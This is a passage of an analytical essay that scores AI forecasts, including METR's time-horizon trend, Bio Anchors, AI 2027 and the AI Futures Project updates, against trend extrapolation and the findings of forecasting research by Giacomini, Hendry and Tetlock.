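On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a forecast that is easy to score. She predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast a little in case progress had sped up.

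Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. With less than a month to go, her first forecast looks very accurate and her second looks much too high. She changed her mind because of METR's estimate, which had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, so she probably gave one noisy result too much weight. But her second forecast was about the kind of tasks METR was using then, and METR has since changed them.

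#### Can the figures be joined up?

Changing the tasks makes all of these scores less certain. METR's January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of an early version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. The November figures don't quite fit the older ones either. Going from 5.3 hours to 27 in a year means doubling about every five months, but Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that faster rate held all year, the best model of November 2025 would score only about 2.7 hours on the new scale.

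*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, finds that the doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% however the blogger treated the human task times, while the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and the blogger didn't have the data to check.

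Measuring very long tasks is also hard. In January METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's existing tasks.

Another complaint is that equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through that range. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, which started from an hour, already above that range.

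### Does the scale measure what matters?

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. It also notes that its estimates of how long tasks take people are for someone new to the project, who would be slower than an experienced employee. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

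The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when models that reason at length appeared, but cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

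Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the harshest version of this objection. It compares the charts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. Naam uses a general index of AI ability to estimate where the METR trend would put the best models in September 2026, and gets a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

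Some of that gap comes from his estimate. METR's own figure two months later was up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter. But even if 26.7 hours is ten times too high, the remaining gap is more than tenfold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion on a smaller scale. Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

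A short time horizon can still grow quickly. If the horizon for messy work is 12 minutes but doubles every four months, it will pass 27 hours in about two and a half years. Naam says OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend in the charts between June and October. Slow growth would be more damaging than the gap itself, but four months is too short a period to establish a trend.

The objection matters because, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople post the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The scenario *AI 2027* also used the series. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job.

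### The verdicts

| Forecast | Verdict | Rival forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moore (1975): transistors per chip double every two years | Hit for nearly fifty years | "No change" misses |
| Clock speeds keep rising after 2004 as in the previous decade | Miss | "No change" is far closer |
| Solar costs fall by 10% a year, 2010–2020 | Partial, too slow | Energy-economy models miss by much more |
| Von Foerster (1960): population heads for infinity in November 2026 | Miss | Growth at the 1950s rate comes much closer |
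| US income per head: the 1880–1929 trend extended to 1987 | Hit, in a hindcast | Hansen's stagnation misses |
| Japanese income per head: the 1950–73 trend extended to 2000 | Miss | Growth at the American rate comes close |
| METR's slow trend (March 2025): about 7 hours by November 2026 | Partial, too slow | "No change" is further off |
| METR's fast trend (March 2025): about 32 hours by November 2026 | Hit, if the new tasks are comparable | The same |
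| Cotra (January 2026): 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Probable hit | The long-run trend is a little low |
| Cotra (March 2026): over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Probable miss | Her January forecast is closer |

Trend extrapolation was more accurate than the grand theories overall, and much more accurate for the cost of technology. It did badly when the curve accelerated towards infinity, when a physical constraint interfered, or when a country was catching up with more advanced economies.

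### Which trend to extend

A forecaster of transformative AI still has to choose which series to extend. Starting from 27 hours, METR's measure would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in September 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven. It is hard to imagine that AI able to do a year's skilled work by itself would leave the economy unchanged. But if American income per head keeps growing by 2% a year, it will be 22% higher in 2036 than today, and nothing transformative will have happened.

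Both series have good records, and so far they haven't contradicted each other. The time horizon has risen about 27-fold since March 2025, while American productivity grew by an unremarkable 2.4% over the past year. The forecasts diverge because people who extend the time horizon assume that rising ability will eventually change output, while people who extend productivity growth assume that it will keep making little difference. Extending the trends can't show which assumption is right, because neither series measures how ability turns into output.

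Solar power's share of the electricity supply stayed small for decades while its price fell. The price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,300 between 1956 and 2013, yet in 2013 solar still produced less than 1% of the world's electricity. A forecaster who extrapolated that share would have dismissed solar, although one who expected the falling price to transform the industry would have been wrong for more than fifty years. Solar then became cheaper than its competitors in many places, and by 2024 it produced about 7% of the world's electricity. The price trend was useful for predicting when solar would take off, but only to forecasters who also knew how cheap it had to become to compete.

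AI has no agreed equivalent of that price. It might be a time horizon of a month or a year, a much higher success rate, or the ability to handle messy work, and each would give a different date. American income has a longer record than the AI trends, but that doesn't settle which to extrapolate, since von Foerster's population forecast failed despite nearly two thousand years of data. A forecaster can reasonably start from the income trend for the next year or two, because output changes slowly and AI has barely affected it so far. Extending the trend for ten years is a much stronger assumption, because AI would have to improve enormously without making much difference to growth.

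## Models that combine a mechanism with measured trends

Predicting when solar power would take off required knowing both the trend in its price and the price at which it could compete. Hybrid models are meant to provide the equivalent of both for AI by feeding measured trends into a stated mechanism. Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, has the longest record. Its mechanism is that AI improves as developers train it with more computation, and Cotra used biology to guess how much computation human-level AI needs.

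### How Bio Anchors works

For the first step, nobody knew the answer, so Cotra made several guesses, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. The central anchors start from the computing power of a human brain and adjust for how far ahead the system must plan, since learning from tasks that last years takes far more training than learning from tasks that last seconds. The highest anchor is about 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation animal brains have performed during evolution.

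The second step is to project effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Each year it grows by

growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The last step is to find when effective compute reaches the amount needed:

years = log(needed/available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. If human-level AI needs 10^35, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. By Cotra's figures, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 22 years, around 2042. Her median estimate was in the early 2050s, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly later.

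### One wrong number

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander checks these inputs using a 2025 report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Developers also trained their models for longer, which she had ignored, so raw computing power grew 3.6-fold a year rather than the roughly 2.8-fold her figures implied.

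Her big error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when their annual gain was threefold. With that gain included, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Actual computing power, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's computing power, actual algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
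| Both actual | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes most of the error. Cotra's main source for that estimate was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but not at a human-level system that didn't exist yet.

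This argument was sensible, but it moved Cotra's estimate in the wrong direction. Even the paper's own figure, though, would have cut the 22 years only to 18. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

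Errors in the anchors matter less, unless they are enormous. If human-level AI needs ten times more computation than expected, it arrives 1.8 years later at the lower growth rate and one year later at the higher. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. But the anchors span a wide range. At 10.7-fold growth, getting from GPT-3 to the evolution anchor would take about 17.5 years, compared with 12 years to reach 10^35.

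Crox also put the new figures into an updated version of the model and got a date of 2030, which Alexander says matches the current mood. That agreement is mildly encouraging, but other forecasters may be wrong, and the corrected model's fit to the years up to 2025 shouldn't count in its favor.

### Which critics were right?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if the existing approach wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. Alexander thinks that no such new approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

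Some readers think the review is too lenient on Bio Anchors. Since 2024, models have improved partly by reasoning at length before they answer, which these critics consider the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander replies that the effect of this reasoning is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. The critics also object to his point about the anchors, because the fact that two absurd guesses cancel out is no evidence that the guesses between them are good.

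I think the critics are right about the anchors, but the argument about reasoning is hard to settle. A forecaster can call reasoning a new approach or a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and Cotra's model allows for such gains. That flexibility makes the model harder to prove wrong.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two inputs. He worried mainly about the assumption that Moore's law would continue, which turned out not to be the problem. But he also complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

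Events have most clearly supported Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such important rates. If Cotra had given equal chances to yearly gains of 30%, 70% and 200%, with twelve orders of magnitude to cover, the forecast dates for human-level AI would have been about 2042, 2038 and 2033. That would have meant a one-in-three chance by 2035, whereas a single value of 30% gives no chance by then. Cotra's full model allowed for different anchors, but it put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's typical forecast.

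### AI 2027

Bio Anchors leaves out the feedback in which better AI speeds up research. Tom Davidson added it in 2023, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario based on the same mechanism. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence later that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they thought it could take much longer.

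The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's authors, finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the best score rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. METR's time horizon was almost exactly on pace with a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they first published, which contained an error.

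The 65% also depends on the authors' choice to average by category, which they made because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% to 84%. In August 2026 they raised the estimate to 70–90%, after dropping the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. Dropping them makes sense for measuring current speed, but it makes the scenario's record look better than it is.

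None of these grades tests the scenario's central claim, because the scenario predicted the dramatic acceleration for 2027. A forecaster who expected steady growth and no feedback could have done equally well on most of the predictions for 2025.

### Dates that moved both ways

The same group published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the forecast dates moved later. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

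The forecasts then moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had given the latest dates in 2025, moved its forecast for a similar milestone less, from 2032 to 2031 (*AI 2027 Update*, 2026).

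Kokotajlo's change came partly from data. New models continued the fast trend, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

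In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The first row below uses Kokotajlo's estimates, and each of the others changes one of them:

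| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The last two rows use real estimates of current uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. So the date depends more on how much AI helps programmers today, which companies could measure, than on how much help would count as full automation.

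All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, so the methods were less independent than they looked. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

### The surprise in November

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported results the model had not predicted. It gave outsiders their first detailed look at whether AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

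In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, that version's log score is below ln(0.04) = −3.2, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored −0.69. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027.

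They reached this partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. That step alone gives a median of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it relies on the few runs that had been least likely under the model. A simpler method, extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, also gives 2027.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3-fold, much closer to the August model's forecast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Naam calls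 the redactions irresponsible and points out that the time horizons in AI 2027 are more than 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own research.

### The part that rests on judgement

Critics of AI 2027 complained in 2025 that its accelerating part came more from the authors' intuitions than from data. The same problem affects attempts to estimate how much faster researchers are working now. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. Since computing power isn't growing twice as fast, she reasons that algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and she puts the figure at roughly 2.5 to 3 times.

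Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, in which case

speed of algorithmic progress = (research labour)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

To make algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computing power, labour must increase ninefold (3²). Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase.

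That agreement depends on the exponent of 0.5, which is an assumption. An exponent of 0.7 would require only a fivefold increase in labour, while 0.3 would require a 39-fold increase. The same exponent affects how quickly future AI would accelerate research, so two forecasters who accept all of METR's data can still disagree about whether progress will explode or a shortage of computing power will limit it.

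### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often more reliable than theory for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI can't do at all, he argues, there is no useful trend, so forecasters should reason from first principles about how hard the task is.

Erdil's main evidence is how badly people have predicted AI's new abilities from its old ones. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Frey and Osborne thought computers would do best at tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, shortly before machine learning made writing them out unnecessary. Erdil also criticises Daron Acemoglu's low forecast of AI's economic effects because it counts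 only tasks that existing kinds of AI could do.

For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil uses the brain as proof of what is possible. He estimates that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. By about 2023, AI developers had trained models with more computation than that without matching people, so he concludes that their algorithms must be worse than the brain's. He estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's algorithm, and that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025.

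If the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up at any of the 15 orders of magnitude in between, and total spending on computation rises 1,000-fold (three orders of magnitude) by 2030, the chance of finding it by then is about 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

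The calculation is clear, but its result depends mostly on the "equally likely" assumption, which no measurement supports. Forecasters can start from first-principles reasoning when there is no trend, and it can give them a reason not to assume that the chance is zero, but they shouldn't use it to produce a confident date.

Erdil's argument about which tasks AI will master first is more persuasive. Evolution has had a very long time to improve how animals see and move, but very little to improve abstract reasoning. He therefore expected AI to match people at scientific reasoning before physical tasks. A 2023 study, by contrast, had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job was safe from language models. AI's later success with famous mathematical problems fits Erdil's expectation. His argument would let forecasters extrapolate progress in mathematics while staying much less certain about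 robots.

### What sets these models apart

Hansen's theory also had a measurable input, population growth, and correcting it would have saved his forecast. Most of the grand theories have no such input. Nobody can measure how far institutions have progressed towards Perez's golden age, or say in advance how strong Marx's counteracting forces will be. In Bio Anchors, spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency are separate numbers, so Crox could correct each one and keep the rest.

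Critics can also correct the feedback loop one step at a time. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides it into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's report, he thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. His view of the second has changed only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. He thinks the third is probably a little stronger. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion of progress will follow.

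A model that is easy to correct can still be inaccurate. Cotra's error was visible within a few years, but anyone who had planned around the 2050s would have lost those years. Forecasters can't check a hybrid model's threshold for human-level AI until AI reaches it, so that part of the model is no more testable than a grand theory.

Frequent revisions are another problem because the last forecast before an event will nearly always look good. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow development, those forecasts will be void, much as wars and population growth voided part of Keynes's forecast.

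### The verdicts

| Forecast | Verdict | Rival forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020): growth in AI spending and fall in computing costs | Hit | Extending the trends is the same forecast |
| Bio Anchors: algorithms become 30% more efficient a year | Miss, far too low | The 70% in its main source is closer, but also too low |
| Bio Anchors: human-level AI around the 2050s | Not yet due; probably too late | The same model with newer data gives 2030 |
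| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Miss | "No change" is closer |
| AI 2027: OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Hit | "No change" misses |
| AI 2027: AI automates coding in early 2027 | Not yet due | FutureSearch's 2031 is not due either |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026): under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Probable miss, if METR is right | A coin toss does better |

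## What forecasting research says about theory and extrapolation

The few dozen forecasts scored so far are not enough to show why theory and extrapolation sometimes fail. Economists and psychologists have studied many thousands of other forecasts, mostly about inflation, growth and politics.

Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, reviewed the economists' evidence. She judged theory against a benchmark, as the earlier sections do, because every theoretical model simplifies the economy and is wrong somewhere.

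### False theories that help and true ones that hurt

Giacomini also points out that a false theory can improve a forecast and that a true one may not. Suppose a series grows by 2% a year on average but typically strays from that by 3 percentage points in any one year. A forecaster who averages ten years of data will typically misjudge the average by 0.95 points (3/√10). A second forecaster, relying on a false theory that puts the average at 2.5%, will be off by only 0.5 points. With a hundred years of data, the typical error from averaging falls to 0.3 points, which makes averaging more accurate than the theory.

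A true theory can make a forecast worse for a similar reason. Suppose an ageing population lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points. If the forecaster has to estimate that effect from scarce data, and the estimate is typically off by 0.4 points, it would be better to leave ageing out.

So theory is most likely to help when the data cover only a short period. This gives some reason to use theory in forecasting AI, since METR's time-horizon series goes back only to 2019, but the theory still has to be roughly right.

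### Which uses of theory have worked

Economists have tested one kind of theoretical model especially thoroughly, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Central banks use these large models, which derive the behavior of the whole economy from assumptions about the choices of households and firms. The best known is by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters. Giacomini concludes that simple statistical models and surveys of forecasters generally beat it on inflation, interest rates and near-term output growth. It had a marginal advantage only on output growth about two years ahead. Its forecasts also got worse after it was published in 2007, perhaps because Smets and Wouters had made some of their choices after seeing the earlier data.

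Forecasts that rely less on theory haven't done much better. Since 1983, economists trying to forecast exchange rates have struggled to beat a forecast of "no change". A referee of Giacomini's paper suggested counting this as a success for theory. If traders already use all the available information, theory predicts that today's rate should be about the best forecast of tomorrow's.

Accounting identities, which are true by definition, have a better record. One example is that national output equals the sum of the output of every industry. A forecaster can predict the parts separately and add them up, and researchers have improved forecasts of prices and air travel this way. Gordon used an identity to forecast from output per hour and hours per head, and Cotra used one to divide effective compute into spending, chip prices and algorithms. An identity can't show how the parts will change, but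 it makes a bad guess about one of them easier to find.

There is also some evidence that longer-range forecasts improve when they use long-run relationships between series that wander but stay roughly in proportion, such as income and consumption.

A theory's usefulness can depend on what the forecast is for. Giacomini and a colleague tested the theory that bond prices leave no room for riskless profit. It was no more useful than assuming that interest rates follow a random walk when they measured average squared error, but it was useful when they measured the profits of an investor who used it to choose bonds.

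### When the average moves

Long-run relationships help with forecasting only while they remain stable. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources of forecast error, including bad data, poor estimates and random shocks. They conclude that location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level or growth rate of a series, do the most damage. Changes in how strongly one variable responds to another matter much less.

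Suppose an economist's model assumes that growth averages 2% a year and that half of any gap from that average closes each year. Growth then jumps from 2% to 4%. The economist doesn't know whether the true average has moved to 4% or the jump is temporary.

| Years ahead | Model's forecast | "No change" | Growth if the average has moved | Growth after a temporary spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
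| 2 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

If average growth has risen, the no-change forecaster is wrong only once, in the year of the jump. The model keeps forecasting a slowdown, which never comes, until someone updates the average. Over the four years, it implies that output will rise by 10%, but output actually rises by 17%. The economist may have been completely right about how growth recovers from a disturbance and still forecast badly.

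If the jump was a temporary spike, the model is exactly right and the no-change forecast is 1.9 points too high by the fourth year.

Nobody can tell the two cases apart in the year of the jump. A year later, the model's forecast of 3% is either correct or a point too low. Hendry and Clements recommend adding recent errors like this to the next forecasts. In the example, adding one point each year raises the forecasts to 4%, which is right if the average has moved. But if a one-off event caused the error instead, the correction would raise the forecasts for no good reason, so they suggest testing for a shift before correcting.

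A forecaster could also average the two forecasts. Four years ahead, this gives 3.1%, which is wrong by about 0.9 points in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, the average squared error is half what it would be for either forecast alone. Hendry and Clements think this is one reason combining forecasts so often improves accuracy.

Real forecasters have made the same error as the model for years at a time. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi 2021) shows that the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters predicted too little inflation in the 1970s, then too much for two decades after 1980. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, four in a row would fall on the same side only one time in eight, so a longer run strongly suggests that the average has moved.

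Location shifts also help explain why crude methods do well in forecasting competitions. According to Hendry and Clements, these methods win because they adapt quickly, not because they are simple. A straight line fitted to a series' whole history is also simple, but it forecasts badly because it doesn't adjust to the series' current level. The advantage of crude methods fades at longer horizons. In one study Hendry and Clements cite, crude methods beat the Norwegian central bank's model up to a year ahead, but the bank's model did better three years ahead.

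No forecasting method can adapt to a shift that happens after the forecast is made. Hendry (2018), in *Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics*, gives the example of Japanese exports, whose growth looked well behaved from 2000 to 2008 and then collapsed. Transformative AI would be a location shift in economic growth. A no-change forecast would catch up within a year or so of its arrival, which is too late for someone who wants ten years' warning.

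Economists disagree about whether more theory would help. Hendry and Clements doubt it, because theory doesn't usually explain when averages will shift. Giacomini is more hopeful that it could help forecasters find relationships that stay stable. She and Giuseppe Ragusa adjusted forecasts from a statistical model of 22 variables just enough to fit a theory of how households choose between spending now and later. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate over 1980–2009. Hendry later made a similar proposal, that theory should be "retained, but not imposed", so that forecasters can depart from it when the data contradict it. Both are arguments for combining theory with statistical models, though one successful test is only weak evidence.

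### Tetlock's experts

According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, who had more than 12 years' experience on average. The experts made 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years.

Tetlock usually asked the experts to divide ten points among three outcomes. Collins's example in *Expert Political judgment* is GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. At three probabilities per question, the total is roughly 27,500 predictions.

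Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Overconfidence can easily cancel out the benefit of years of study. For example, suppose an expert always gives one outcome 80% and the other two 10% each. The favoured outcome has to happen about 58% of the time for the expert to match the average log score of someone who gives each outcome a third. If it happens only a third of the time, the expert's average score is −1.61, compared with −1.10 for equal probabilities.

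Tetlock called experts who interpret events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many "foxes". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing and the foxes a little better. In a summary of Tetlock's book, the investment research site CXO Advisory attributes the hedgehogs' poor results to predicting too much change. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, where knowing more seems to have made them less flexible. But even the most fox-like experts were much less accurate than formal statistical models.

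Most of the people who made the theory-driven forecasts in the earlier sections look like hedgehogs, and many of them did predict too much change. But Tetlock's result doesn't settle whether their theories are useful, because a fox could use Marx or Perez as one idea among several. An average over thousands of mostly uneventful questions is also weak evidence about rare turning points, where theory is supposed to help. However, hedgehogs who foresee a real turning point have usually predicted several false ones too, and their listeners can't tell beforehand which predictions are right.

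### Skilled forecasters and AI

Some people do forecast politics well. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. The team called the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters".

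These skills haven't carried over well to AI. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four questions about AI test results. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups were much too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't sceptical of all progress.

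In a separate survey, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, forecast how AI would advance in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they did much better on test scores.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
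| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | Superforecasters $4.50/kg, experts $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | Superforecasters 0.32 million tonnes, experts 0.60 million | 0.01 million tonnes |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey median 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), end of 2025 | Survey median 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey median 62% | 82% |
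| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. But many respondents had also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The questions favoured simple rules, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risks, which makes it harder to choose whose views to trust.

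Forecasters who extrapolate can also choose the wrong trend. In April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.5 and 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. METR's figures since 2023 showed a doubling in little more than four months, which would have given nearly 6 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

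#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025 the same panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The median forecast was about 20% for both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the previous 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is 18% without any help from AI, so the panel seems to have expected AI to change the rate very little.

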